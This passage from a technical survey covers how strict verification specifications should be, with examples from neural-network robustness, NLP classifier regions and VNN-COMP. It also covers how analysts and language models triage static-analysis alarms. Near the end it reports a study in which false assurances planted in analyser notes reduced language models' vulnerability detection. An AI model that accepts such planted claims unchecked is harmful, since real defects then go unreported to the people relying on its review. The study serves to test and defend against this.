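Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, question another assumption of the reply, that every image has one definite label. A photograph of a dog from behind may look like a cat. They estimate how much the classes overlap and calculate that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10, a ceiling that falls as the radius grows. The best certified accuracy by 2023 was 62.84%. The ceiling may be too low, since Bartoldson and colleagues' network resisted attacks on more than 67.49% of images,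 though an attack can miss violations.

### Over-robustness in graphs

On artificial data, researchers can calculate the correct label instead of asking people. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) uses randomly generated networks in which points of the same class are more likely to be connected. The researchers used the known probabilities to work out the most likely class of each point before and after an attacker changed its connections. A classifier is *over-robust* if it keeps its answer after the correct one has changed.

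In one setting, changing three connections altered the correct class of 46.8% of the points. In another, 30.3% of the robustness usually measured for a common type of graph classifier was over-robustness. Giving the classifier access to the known labels of other points reduced this to 20.9% without making it less accurate. The usual ranking of classifiers by robustness stayed the same when the attack was strong, but could change considerably when it was weak. Gosch and colleagues could not measure over-robustness directly on real graphs because the true probabilities are unknown, but they found similar patterns there.

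### Work since 2025

Some recent definitions, such as the one in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), count a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. This corrects the definition, but a verifier cannot check the condition without knowing the true label of every altered input.

Researchers can at least test samples of altered images on people. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) showed its altered images to six people, who still identified more than 93% correctly at every level of difficulty. But in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) altered two photographs within the usual limit of 8/255 until a classifier mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes,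 mostly made the same mistakes. Two images cannot show how common this is, but they show that changes within that limit can alter what people see.

Robust training at small radii has not given classifiers human categories either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, on each of which two of four robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two was right. Each of the four matched people's choices about half the time, partly because exactly one classifier in each pair can match a given choice. For a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The experiment does not measure ε*(x), because the images were new rather than small alterations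 of existing ones.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered photographs until they looked like coloured noise, yet the classifiers kept their original answers with almost complete confidence. Training for robustness did not prevent this. The changes were far larger than the usual radii and mostly produced images that belong to no class, so they show excessive invariance but not certified errors.

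Some work still treats a larger certified radius as stronger robustness, for example *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026). But *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that certificates for detectors of harmful text requests, some of which have an infinite radius, can mislead because a short addition may change what a request means. With such a certificate, a detector that flags "how to break into a house" would have to keep flagging it even after someone adds "and how to stop burglars who try".

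## How is the strictness of a specification chosen?

A specification needs numbers, such as a radius, a minimum gap or a range of acceptable outputs, but the requirement rarely supplies them. Engineers may copy a value that others use, ask an expert for a margin, take the largest value a verifier can prove, or derive a region from data or from the network itself. Teams that check conventional software often start from the number of false alarms programmers will tolerate.

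| Method | What it optimises | Distortion it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Comparison between tools and networks | Loose at small radii, mismatched at large ones |
| Expert margin | Avoiding whichever error the expert fears more | Usually strict, with more harmless and spurious alarms |
| Largest provable region | Size of the guarantee for one network | Loose where the network is fragile, mismatched where it is too invariant |
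| Region built from data | Coverage of realistic inputs | Mismatched: leaves out unseen inputs and takes in wrong ones |
| Activation pattern | Coverage of inputs that the network treats alike | Mismatched in the same places where the network is wrong |
| Ceiling on false alarms | Users' time | Loose, with more missed violations |

### Convention

In VNN-COMP, the yearly contest for verifiers, whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its radius. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the proposers' explanations. A benchmark on traffic signs tests each image at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. A benchmark on vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, uses a radius of 1/255, at which its designers had also trained one of the two networks. Shared values like these make tools easy to compare, but an engineer can't use them to determine which of the five traffic-sign radii matches the shade and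 faded paint on real signs.

Designers also choose problems that separate good verifiers from bad ones. For the vision transformers, they removed images for which an attack found a counterexample and images that a simple verifier could already handle. The share of the remaining problems that a tool proves is therefore a poor measure of how robust the networks are on ordinary images. For the benchmark on electric grids, the designers adjusted the variation in demand and the permitted breach of the operating limits, testing each time whether a simple attack could easily find a violation. This makes for a good contest, but a power company that set its limits this way would be fitting the specification to the network it wanted to check.

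Conventional radii are usually too small to reach new inputs. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured the distances between images of the same handwritten digit in MNIST. Even the closest pairs were much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 contest, so proofs around every training image would cover none of the test images. But a larger radius can include images that the network misreads. In one of the paper's examples, the network misreads an altered image only 0.2 away from a training image of a 1, while a genuine test image of a 1 lies further away. A radius large enough to reach the test image would also include the misread one. At 0.3, people read some altered digits differently, as the previous section described.

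### Expert margins

Specialists can often define a requirement more fully than is possible from a dataset alone. Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark of networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some of its specifications require the estimate to fall in an expected range when the readings fall in given ranges. Others allow between 2 and 16 of the readings to be off by 5% to 40%, or require the estimate to move in the right direction when a reading shifts.

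An expert who fears missed violations will make the specification stricter by narrowing the range of allowed outputs or widening the range of inputs. When several cautious people do this, the specification can become much too strict. Suppose a car needs a gap of 2 m. One engineer adds half a metre for worn tyres, another adds half a metre for sensor error, and a reviewer adds a metre to be safe. The specification now requires 4 m, so the safe network A from the earlier example, which always leaves at least 3 m, fails. Each addition seemed reasonable, but nobody checked the total against the 2 m the car needs. If the engineers record each margin separately, whoever later handles the alarms can at least see which margins a 3 m gap doesn't cover.

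Researchers sometimes build a safety margin into the data labels before anyone writes a formula. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied the kind of classifier used in the safeNLP benchmark, which has to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. Their data contain 2,720 questions that clearly call for disclosure and 680 that are ambiguous. They put both in the same class because a needless disclosure is inconvenient, while a missing one may break the law. The classifier must therefore trigger a disclosure for the 680 ambiguous questions, even if people would have accepted either answer.

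Some margins loosen a specification. One VNN-COMP benchmark compares a network that steers a taxiing aircraft with a simpler linear model of the same controller. The network's output must match the model's to within an allowance for uncertainty. A larger allowance lets a network make more steering errors and still pass.

### The largest region that can be proved

An engineer can also choose the radius by raising it until the verifier's proof fails, then reporting the last value that worked. The result is a true statement about the network and comes with no alarms, but it doesn't test the network, because every network passes at its own largest provable radius. Someone still has to decide the smallest acceptable radius.

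A larger provable radius isn't always better. The lamp from the previous section has a brightness of 0.3, and the correct switch from "off" to "on" is at 0.5. An accurate classifier therefore keeps its answer for any change smaller than 0.2. A classifier that wrongly switches at 0.65 keeps its answer for any change smaller than 0.35, so its certified region is larger, but all the answers in the extra part are wrong. A third classifier that switches at 0.4 has a radius of only 0.1. This small radius correctly indicates that the third classifier is too sensitive, but ranking by radius also puts the second classifier above the accurate one.

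The radius also depends on the verifier. A coarse verifier fails at a smaller radius than a precise one would, so the engineer ends up with a looser specification for reasons unrelated to the network or the requirement.

### Radius and coverage for language classifiers

Casadio and colleagues measured the drawbacks of different choices of radius. They used the chatbot questions and a second dataset of 2,917 medical and non-medical queries, in which the classifier must identify the medical ones so that a chatbot can decline to give advice. As in safeNLP, a small network classifies each sentence, which is represented as a list of 30 numbers.

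They drew a box around each sentence of the class to be recognised, extending ε in both directions along each of the 30 numbers. They then used ERAN, an incomplete verifier based on abstract interpretation, to try to prove that the network gives the right label throughout the box. They also measured coverage, the share of new sentences that fall inside at least one box. They made these new sentences by altering the originals, mostly with typing errors and small changes to words, such as repeating a word or changing the tense. For the medical queries, they added rewordings by Polyjuice, a program that generates variants of a sentence.

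| Region | Chatbot: boxes proved | Chatbot: sentences covered | Medical: boxes proved | Medical: sentences covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| One large box for the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

At the small radius, the proofs succeed, but the boxes contain very few new sentences, only 10 of 11,209 on the medical data. At the larger radius, the boxes contain many more sentences, but the coverage figure includes boxes that were not proved. On the chatbot data, the boxes cover 38.47% of the sentences, but ERAN proved none of the boxes, so none of those sentences has a guarantee. Someone who read only the columns of proved boxes would choose ε = 0.005 and get what Casadio and colleagues call "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless results".

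Enlarging the boxes is an inefficient way to gain coverage. In 30 dimensions, making the radius ten times as large multiplies each box's volume by 10³⁰, while coverage on the chatbot data grows about twentyfold. Even the single large box, which the researchers trimmed to exclude sentences from the other class, misses about half of the new chatbot questions.

ERAN can fail to prove a specification that the network satisfies. When Casadio and colleagues switched to Marabou, a complete verifier, the proved share at ε = 0.05 rose from 5.00% to 37.96% on the medical data. The network and the boxes were the same, so ERAN's imprecision caused its failure on about a third of the boxes. On the chatbot data, the share rose only from 0.00% to 1.79%. Most of the failures there are probably real violations of the specification, though Marabou may have run out of time on some boxes. From ERAN's results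 alone, an engineer would have blamed the radius in both cases.

### Regions built from reworded sentences

A box with equal sides allows the same change in every direction, but rewording a sentence changes its 30 numbers much more in some directions than in others. Casadio and colleagues therefore used the method behind safeNLP, drawing the smallest box around each sentence and its variants. They made the variants by changing letters or words or by using a program to reword the sentence. To fit the boxes more tightly, they first rotated the coordinates so that the axes follow the directions in which the data vary most.

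On the chatbot data, boxes built from word changes had roughly the same volume as those with ε = 0.05, but they covered more of the new sentences (47.67% instead of 38.47%), and Marabou proved more of the boxes (11.69% instead of 1.79%). On the medical data, boxes built from Polyjuice's rewordings raised the proved share from 37.96% to 61.57%, even though their average volume was about 200 times as large. Coverage hardly changed, at 28.74%. The shape of a region can thus matter more than its size. The coverage figures for these boxes are somewhat inflated, because the researchers made the new sentences with the same kinds of change they had used to build the boxes.

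The researchers also repeatedly searched each box for the point that the network handled worst and trained the network on it. This further raised the share of boxes that Marabou proved, to 45.12% of the word-change boxes and 82.24% of the Polyjuice boxes, but lowered accuracy on the original test sentences by about one percentage point.

They also ran several verifiers on the medical network trained in this way:

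| Verifier | Shape of region | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Rotated box | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Rotated box | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Rotated box | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotope | 55.73% |
| CORA | Rotated box | 29.10% |

The four runs on rotated boxes use the same specification, yet the proved share ranges from 29% to 88%. CORA's gain with zonotopes may come partly from a less strict specification. A zonotope is a shape with slanted sides that can fit a group of points more tightly than a box, leaving out corners where no sentence lies. A team that loosened its specification until 80% of the regions passed could stop at once with α,β-CROWN, but would have to keep loosening it with CORA.

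### Embedding error

A region around a group of sentences may also contain a sentence with a different meaning. The specification then requires the wrong answer for that sentence, and a proof that the model meets the specification is a proof that it gives the wrong answer. Casadio and colleagues measure this problem with the *embedding error*, the share of regions that contain at least one known sentence from another class.

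The experiment used 16 variants of each sentence, including rewordings by Vicuna, a language model. One version kept only variants whose lists of numbers pointed in nearly the same direction as the original's, which made the boxes smaller by several orders of magnitude. With the best network for each dataset, Marabou verified 21.89% of the filtered boxes on the chatbot data and 73.47% on the medical data. The verified boxes contained 21.65% of the variants in the chatbot data and 70.6% of those in the medical data. These last two figures count only sentences with a guarantee, unlike the earlier coverage figures.

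The embedding error was always zero on the medical data and at most 0.09% (3 of 3,400 boxes) on the chatbot data. One of the misplaced sentences, "You a chump" (a variant of "Are you a chump?"), ended up among the questions about being a robot. In the worst case, 101 of the 40,270 variants from the other class fell inside a box.

These small figures count only intruders from sentences labelled as the other class. The embedding error misses variants that lost their meaning while the researchers were building the boxes, because the researchers recorded them as correct examples. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings of chatbot sentences. One judged that 20% no longer deserved the label, and the other judged that 24% didn't. For example, Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into a question about whether the listener takes pleasure in conversation. Each box included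 up to five of Vicuna's rewordings, so many boxes probably contained a sentence that does not ask about identity at all. The sample was small, and the two people often disagreed about which sentences had changed class. The filter removed about a third of Vicuna's rewordings of the chatbot questions, but Casadio and colleagues could not say whether it removed the right ones.

Training on such regions moves a classifier towards the specification, including its mistakes. After this training, the chatbot classifier caught 99% of disclosure questions, up from 91%, but only 85% of its "disclose" verdicts were correct, down from 96%. Casadio and colleagues accept more unnecessary disclosures because they verify only the class that is dangerous to miss. If a team used the same method to certify sentences as *safe*, a box could wrongly include a dangerous sentence, which the classifier would then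 provably let through.

### Activation patterns

Geng and colleagues define the region using the network's behaviour. For a given image, each ReLU is either active, with a positive output, or inactive, with an output of zero. Images of the same digit tend to activate many of the same ReLUs even when their pixels differ a lot. An *activation pattern* lists some ReLUs that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. An image follows the pattern if it meets these conditions.

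To find a pattern for the digit 1, the researchers run the network on all training images of a 1. They require a ReLU to be active if it is active for at least a share δ of the images, and inactive if it is active for at most 1 − δ of them. At δ = 1, the pattern includes only ReLUs that behave identically on every training image of a 1. A lower δ adds further ReLUs, so fewer images follow the pattern. The specification is then:

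x follows the pattern for 1 ⟹ the network labels x as 1

In this formula, the pattern defines the input condition. It also makes verification easier, because the verifier no longer has to approximate or split the ReLUs that the pattern fixes.

Adding up the counts that Geng and colleagues give for each digit, for the 10,000 test images of MNIST, shows how δ controls strictness:

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases where an image follows another digit's pattern |
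|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

At δ = 1 the specification is stricter because it applies to more inputs, including some that belong to other digits. For any pair of digits, the researchers could construct an input that follows both patterns, and no network can give that input both required labels. At δ = 0.99 they proved that no input follows two patterns at once. For the digit 1, Marabou also proved that every possible image that follows the pattern at δ = 0.99 gets the label 1. That pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, whereas small boxes around the training images covered none.

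A pattern can also hide real failures. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST problems from the 2021 contest in which the network was known to violate local robustness. When they applied the specification only to nearby images that also follow the pattern at δ = 0.99, Marabou proved all seven at a radius of 0.05 and six of them at 0.3. The network still misclassifies the same nearby images, but those images do not follow the pattern, so the new specification allows any answer on them. This is acceptable if the deployed system checks each input against the pattern and sends those that do not follow it to a person or a simpler program. Without such a check, the violations remain but are left out of the report.

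The method has so far worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, no pattern exists at δ = 1. With δ = 0.9, Marabou verified three of seven known failures at a radius of 0.12, and it checked each against only one wrong class.

A follow-up paper, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), combines patterns with the search for the largest provable region. Its method starts from a pattern and removes ReLUs one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the specification. The paper illustrates the effect on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using the inputs that belong to the advisory "weak left" in a head-on encounter. Provable boxes around three reference points covered 4.23% of the area these inputs occupy. A pattern that the three points share covered 10.61%, a pattern learned from the whole area covered 26.36%, and removing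 unneeded ReLUs raised this to 32.43%.

The serious objection is that a specification taken from a network can inherit the network's errors. Suppose the lamp classifier has one hidden ReLU, which becomes active above a brightness of 0.65, and answers "on" when the ReLU is active. Every lamp in the training data that is really off has a brightness below 0.5 and leaves the ReLU inactive. The pattern for "off" is therefore "this ReLU is inactive", and the verifier correctly proves that every input matching this pattern gets the answer "off". But this certifies wrong answers for brightnesses from 0.5 up to 0.65, where the lamp is really on. A box around the "off" lamps would have stopped near 0.5, because its edge would have been set from the data rather than from the network.

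Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that the verified pattern for 1 assigns to the digit 1. They attribute such disagreements to flawed data, because the images they collected also look ambiguous to people. That may well explain most cases on MNIST, but it does not answer the objection, because a network that confuses two classes on clear images would produce the same kind of pattern. Labelled images can expose the problem, as the right-hand column of the table does for the test set, but any part of the region that contains no labelled images stays unchecked.

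### Tolerance for rounding

Small numerical tolerances also change how strict a specification is. Suppose a network computes x/2, and the specification requires an output of at most 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1. The specification holds, with an output of exactly 0.5 at x = 1. If the judges of a contest accept inputs that exceed the range by up to 0.0001, a tool can submit x = 1.0001, with an output of 0.50005, as a counterexample. The tolerance widens the input range, so the judges are applying a stricter specification than the one other tools proved.

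If such a counterexample overturned a tool's correct proof, the tool would score 160 points lower under VNN-COMP's rules, a difference equal to sixteen solved problems. Scoring rules can also decide close placings. Kaulen and colleagues ranked the 2025 entrants under two schemes. NNV and nnenum came fifth and sixth in the official ranking and swapped places in the other.

The 2026 rules, which allow a small discrepancy only in the output, remove this problem. The remaining allowance protects tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from that of the program the judges use to check counterexamples. Two tools can still earn points for opposite answers to the same problem, and Ladner and colleagues call the arrangement a compromise. The judges' program also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the limit could still be classified differently by another version of the software. Under these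 rules, Vibecheck and PyRAT came second and third behind α,β-CROWN, while NNV came fifth and nnenum eleventh.

An engineer outside a contest faces the same choice. Treating tiny violations as rounding errors loosens the output condition by the size of the violations allowed. The engineer should state that allowance in the specification so that readers of the report know what the tool proved.

### A ceiling on false alarms

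For conventional software, the time people have to read warnings often limits how strict a specification can be. In *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, a survey of 55 studies, Wienczkowski (2026) notes that sorting the warnings of static security tools by hand can take more of developers' time than the defects are worth. A team can respond by setting a limit, such as "at most one alarm in ten may be false", and using only rules that meet it.

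Such a ceiling favours loose rules. Suppose a program contains 20 real defects, and a team can choose among three versions of a rule:

| Version | Alarms | Real defects found | Share of alarms that are false | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0 |
| Medium | 40 | 18 | 55% | 2 |
| Loose | 12 | 11 | 8% | 9 |

A ceiling of 10% allows only the loose version, which misses nearly half of the defects. The team will not notice these misses from the false-alarm rate, because that rate is based only on the alarms the team received.

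The choice between the loose and strict versions depends on how serious a missed defect would be. The strict version raises 88 more alarms and finds 9 more defects. If each alarm takes an hour to examine, each extra defect takes about ten hours to find, so the strict version is worth using when missing a defect would be worse than losing that time. A misaligned button on a web page probably falls below that threshold, while an error in flight-control software is far above it, so the same ceiling cannot suit both.

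If the false alarms are spurious, a team can also stay under a ceiling on them without loosening the rule, by making the analysis more precise, as Astrée's developers did. If the alarms are harmless rather than spurious, the team can only change the rule, as Pulse-X does by not reporting most latent errors. Soundy analysers instead limit alarms by accepting gaps in the system model.

Choosing the right strictness would require knowing which kind of alarm is using up the budget. Engineers produce that information whenever they dismiss or confirm a warning, but Wienczkowski found no system that feeds those decisions back into the tool's model of the program.

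## How do analysts triage alarms?

In most software teams, people decide alarm by alarm what to act on. At Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, a static analyser checks every change to the advertising software. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers handle its alarms. A developer reads each alarm alongside the code and decides whether the defect is real. Developers who dismiss an alarm must write down the reason, and a second reviewer checks the dismissal. If the two can't settle the question, more senior colleagues take over. Each of the first two reviews takes about ten minutes, so a false alarm that goes through both takes about 20. Of the 433 alarms in the study, 328 (76%) were false. The share in daily use is higher, above 90%, because the study had to leave out many false alarms with incomplete records.

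Triage in static analysis has up to six steps, though teams often skip some or change the order:

1. *Reproduce* the alarm by finding an input that makes the real program fail.
2. *Find the origin*, which is either the programmer's mistake or the point where the analyser lost information.
3. *Group* alarms with the same origin, so that one decision settles all of them.
4. *Rank* the groups, so that people read the likeliest or most dangerous defects first.
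5. *Fix* the program, or *suppress* the alarm by telling the tool to stop reporting it.
6. *Record* the reason, so that the next reader does not have to repeat the work.

### Tracing an alarm to its origin

If an alarm comes without an input that triggers it, the analyst has no test case to run. In *Understanding the Origin of Alarms in ASTRÉE*, Rival added a method to Astrée that assumes the failure has happened and works backwards to find how the program could have reached it.

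Suppose a program reads a number x, sets y to the absolute value of x, and sets b to "true" if y is above 10 and "false" otherwise. It then requires that whenever b is true, x is either below −10 or above 10. This always holds, but an analyser that tracks each variable separately can establish only that y is at least 0 and that b could be true or false, so it raises an alarm. Working backwards from the failure, the method assumes that b is true and x lies between −10 and 10. Since b is true, y must be above 10. If x is positive, then y = x, so x is above 10. Otherwise y = −x, so x is below −10. Both cases contradict the assumption about x, so no run can reach the failure and the alarm is spurious.

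Rival's second example is a loop that starts with y = 1. Each pass reads a new x, requires y to be positive, and then copies x into y. The backward analysis shows that the first pass cannot fail and that a later pass can fail only if the x read one pass earlier was 0 or less. If the analyst fixes that x at −1 and reruns the ordinary analysis, it shows that the requirement fails in every such run. Such runs exist, so the alarm is real, even though the analysis over-approximates.

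Some alarms stay undecided. A third program reads three positive whole numbers, x, y and z, and requires that x⁴ never equals y⁴ + z⁴. The program never fails, because this is a case of Fermat's Last Theorem, but an analyser of this type could not realistically find the proof.

Rival tried the method on five alarms in early versions of some embedded control programs. Rival first cut each program down to the statements that could affect the alarm, and found that two of the alarms were consequences of two others. The remaining three were real. In one, a misused trigonometric function could pass a negative number to a square root. The analyst had to choose at most four input values per alarm, and the hardest case took a few hours instead of days. Five alarms are a small sample, and bugs were likely in unfinished programs.

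Even a reduced program can contain many statements that have little to do with the alarm. In *Abstract Dependences for Alarm Diagnosis*, Rival narrows the search by following only abnormal values. Suppose an alarm warns that y may reach 1,000. If x is above 5, the program sets y to 1,000x, and otherwise it adds z to y. All three variables can affect the result, so an ordinary dependence analysis keeps them all. But y starts at 5 or less and z is at most 15, so the addition never gives more than 20. The analyst can therefore start with the multiplication, since only it can produce the large value. This shortcut can fail if the large value comes from dividing by a very small number or builds up slowly over many passes through a loop.

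### Grouping and ranking

Alarms tend to come in clusters. *Correlation Exploitation in Error Ranking* (Kremenek, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2004) examined reports that people had already classified, from the Linux operating system and a commercial system of about 800,000 lines. False alarms cluster because an analyser repeats its mistakes. One unusual lock that a checker could not handle caused 14 false alarms in a single file. Real errors cluster because programmers who don't know a rule keep breaking it. Some Linux routines broke the same rule 17, 23 or 28 times.

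Of the Linux reports that shared a function with another report, 85% were in functions whose reports were all real or all false. Shuffling the reports at random reduced this to 41%. But only 35% of all reports shared a function with another, so grouping by function helps with a minority of alarms. Grouping by file covers more alarms but produces more mixed groups. *Repositioning of Static Analysis Alarms*, by Muske, Talluri and Serebrenik, replaces a group of related alarms with one alarm, placed at a point in the program where it can stand for all of them.

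Kremenek and Engler (2003), in *Z-Ranking*, used statistics to decide which alarms people should read first. The idea is that programmers follow most rules most of the time, so a rare failure among many successes is probably a real slip, while a burst of failures suggests that the analyser has misunderstood something. Suppose a tool makes n related checks, of which s pass, and the analyst expects a share p to pass. The score is

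z = (s/n − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.9, three groups of checks might score as follows:

| Group | Checks | Passed | Alarms | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 49 | 1 | 1.9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.9 |
| C | 20 | 6 | 14 | −8.9 |

The analyst reads the alarm in group A first and those in group C last. Group B also has a single alarm, but two checks are too few to show that programmers normally follow the rule.

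A score like this would also put the routine with 28 real violations near the bottom of the list. Kremenek and colleagues addressed this by reordering the reports after each decision the analyst made. A Linux report had a 65% chance of being real before any inspection. That chance rose to 91% if the analyst had already confirmed another report in the same function, and to 99% after two confirmations. On average, their system reduced the number of false alarms that analysts inspected by a factor of two to eight, compared with a random order.

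Ranking alarms helps analysts who can stop before the end of the list. Lee (2017), who found only one real error among 273 buffer-overflow alarms, argues that ranking does not fundamentally reduce the work. Anyone who needs to rule out every error still has to read every alarm.

Guo and Engler report in *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports* that developers also prefer reports in newer, smaller and more actively maintained files, and that they fix easy bugs first while putting off difficult ones that may be critical. Neither how easy a bug is to fix nor how likely it is to be real shows how dangerous it is, so a report with a one-in-ten chance of revealing a brake failure deserves attention before a near-certain spelling mistake in a menu.

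### Suppressed alarms

Researchers often call a warning "actionable" if developers fix it and "unactionable" if they ignore it. Ge, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Actionable Warning Identification*, cite estimates that between 35% and 91% of warnings are unactionable. These estimates describe how developers respond to warnings, and developers may ignore a warning that is correct.

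Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, studied why developers suppress warnings. They searched 1,425 Java projects that use the analysers FindBugs or SpotBugs. Developers can suppress these warnings in a separate filter file or with an annotation in the code. The researchers sampled 368 filter-file suppressions and 340 annotation suppressions, and judged the reason for each from the code.

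| Reason for the suppression | Filter files | Annotations | Type of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misread the code | 5% | 4% | Spurious |
| The tool's assumption did not suit this code | 40% | 34% | Harmless |
| The code was only for testing | 7% | 16% | Harmless |
| The code was outside the scope of the check, for example because a program had generated it | 21% | 11% | Harmless |
| An easy fix that developers put off | 14% | 28% | Real |
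| A major rewrite that developers put off | 13% | 6% | Real |

A more precise analyser would have prevented only about one suppression in twenty. Most of the others came from rules that were stricter than the developers wanted. One rule, for instance, warns when a class defines its own test for equality without a matching "hash code", a number that some data structures use to find objects. The tool detects this correctly, but not every class needs a matching hash code.

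Roughly three in ten suppressions hid correct warnings, so anyone who counts every suppression as a false alarm will overestimate the tool's error rate. The figures are based on outsiders' judgements. SpotBugs annotations have a field where developers can justify a suppression. If they filled it in, later readers would know whether a warning was harmless or somebody meant to come back to it.

### Learned classifiers and data leakage

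Past decisions seem like ideal training data for a program that sorts new alarms. Several studies reported almost perfect results using the "Golden Features", 23 measurements of a warning, its file and the file's history. *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (Kang, Aw and Lo, 2022) reproduced these results and explained why they were so good.

The studies labeled a warning actionable if it had disappeared from the project two years later and its file still existed. But five of the measurements given to the classifier used the same information, which nobody has when a new warning arrives. One of them took the number of actionable warnings in a file, subtracted the number of other warnings and divided by the total. If a file contains only one warning, this gives +1 when the warning is actionable and −1 when it is not, so the classifier receives the label as an input.

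Many warnings also appeared in both the training data and the test data. Removing these duplicates cut the test set from 15,695 warnings to 2,615. Kang and colleagues measured the effect with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. It combines the share of "actionable" verdicts that are right with the share of actionable warnings that the classifier finds.

| Version of the experiment | Average F1 |
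|---|---|
| As in the earlier studies | 0.88 |
| Without the five leaking measurements | 0.38 |
| Also without duplicates | 0.31 |
| Without duplicates, leaking measurements rebuilt from past data only | 0.38 |
| Calling every warning actionable, on the same data as the row above | 0.43 |

The corrected classifier therefore did worse than a rule that ignores the warning altogether.

The labels were also unreliable. Kang and colleagues inspected 1,357 warnings that had disappeared and judged that developers had deliberately fixed only 49% of them. Another 13% were false alarms, and they could not classify the remaining 38%, often because someone had rewritten the code for another reason. Waiting four years instead of two raised the average share of "actionable" warnings from 40% to 54%.

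Some of the researchers on both sides then worked together on *How to Find Actionable Static Analysis Warnings* (Yedida, Kang and colleagues, 2022), which used 768 warnings with labels that people had checked. They measured how often a classifier ranks an actionable warning above an unactionable one, where guessing gives 50%. The old method had a median of 41% across eight projects, and a new one reached 92%. The new method had perfect results on four of the projects, but the projects averaged fewer than 100 warnings each, so a few lucky cases could change the figures considerably.

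### Triage by language models

Language models can read the code around an alarm, so they don't need thousands of labelled examples from the same company. Du and colleagues tested several designs, each with four models, on the 433 alarms from Tencent. In the simplest, the model reads the alarm and judges whether it is real. LLM4SA also gives the model hundreds of lines of related code. LLM4PFA uses static analysis to collect the conditions that must hold for the suspicious value to reach the line where the program would fail. The model then looks up further code as needed and judges whether all the conditions can hold at once. If they can't, the alarm is spurious.

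| Method | False alarms removed | Real defects discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 26–52% | 16–38% |
| LLM4SA | 84–96% | 14–35% |
| LLM4PFA | 94–98% | 12–25% |
| LineVul (an older learned classifier) | 100% | 100% |

LineVul classified every alarm as false and was 76% accurate, because 76% of the alarms were false. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of triage.

LLM4PFA discarded the fewest defects when it used the model Claude Opus 4. Reviewers would then have had about 112 alarms to read instead of 433. About 20 of the remaining alarms were false, and the filter would have discarded about 13 of the 105 real defects. At 10 to 20 minutes an alarm, it would have saved roughly 54 to 107 hours, or four to eight hours for each defect lost. That may be acceptable for an advertising system, but not for flight-control software. Each of the language-model methods takes at most two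 minutes and costs at most 12 cents an alarm, which is little compared with the reviewers' time.

Du and colleagues suggest that such a tool could replace at least one round of review without making it less reliable. This is plausible only if a person still checks the alarms that the model dismisses, because any real defects it misses will be among them. If the model took over the first round and people still made this check, they would read each of the 433 alarms once. They now do about 761 readings because they read the 328 false alarms twice, so the model would save about 43% of the readings.

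*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar design on security alarms. In seven open-source projects, the best model, GPT-5, achieved an F1 score of 0.955 and discarded about 9% of the real vulnerabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.910 on a standard benchmark but only 0.372 on the real projects, so teams should test a model on their own alarms before relying on it. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may discard fewer real defects.

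### Deference to the analyser

A language model that triages alarms also reads the analyser's notes on the code, some of which may be wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models treat such notes. They had eleven model configurations look for vulnerabilities in 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Some of the notes they supplied were true. Others were false assurances that a vulnerable function contained the missing safety check, or false alarms that a repaired function lacked it.

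False assurances reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it. True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

Liu and Gao also tried to remedy this by telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify, which seemed to work at first but failed on new data. They had more success checking each note against the code in a separate request and then telling the model which notes were false. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

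In triage, the notes that most need checking are those that make an alarm look unnecessary. An analyser that skips difficult language features can easily produce a false note of this kind. Earlier reviewers' reasons for dismissing similar alarms also make an alarm look unnecessary and might mislead a model in the same way, although the experiment did not include them.

### Counterexamples from neural networks

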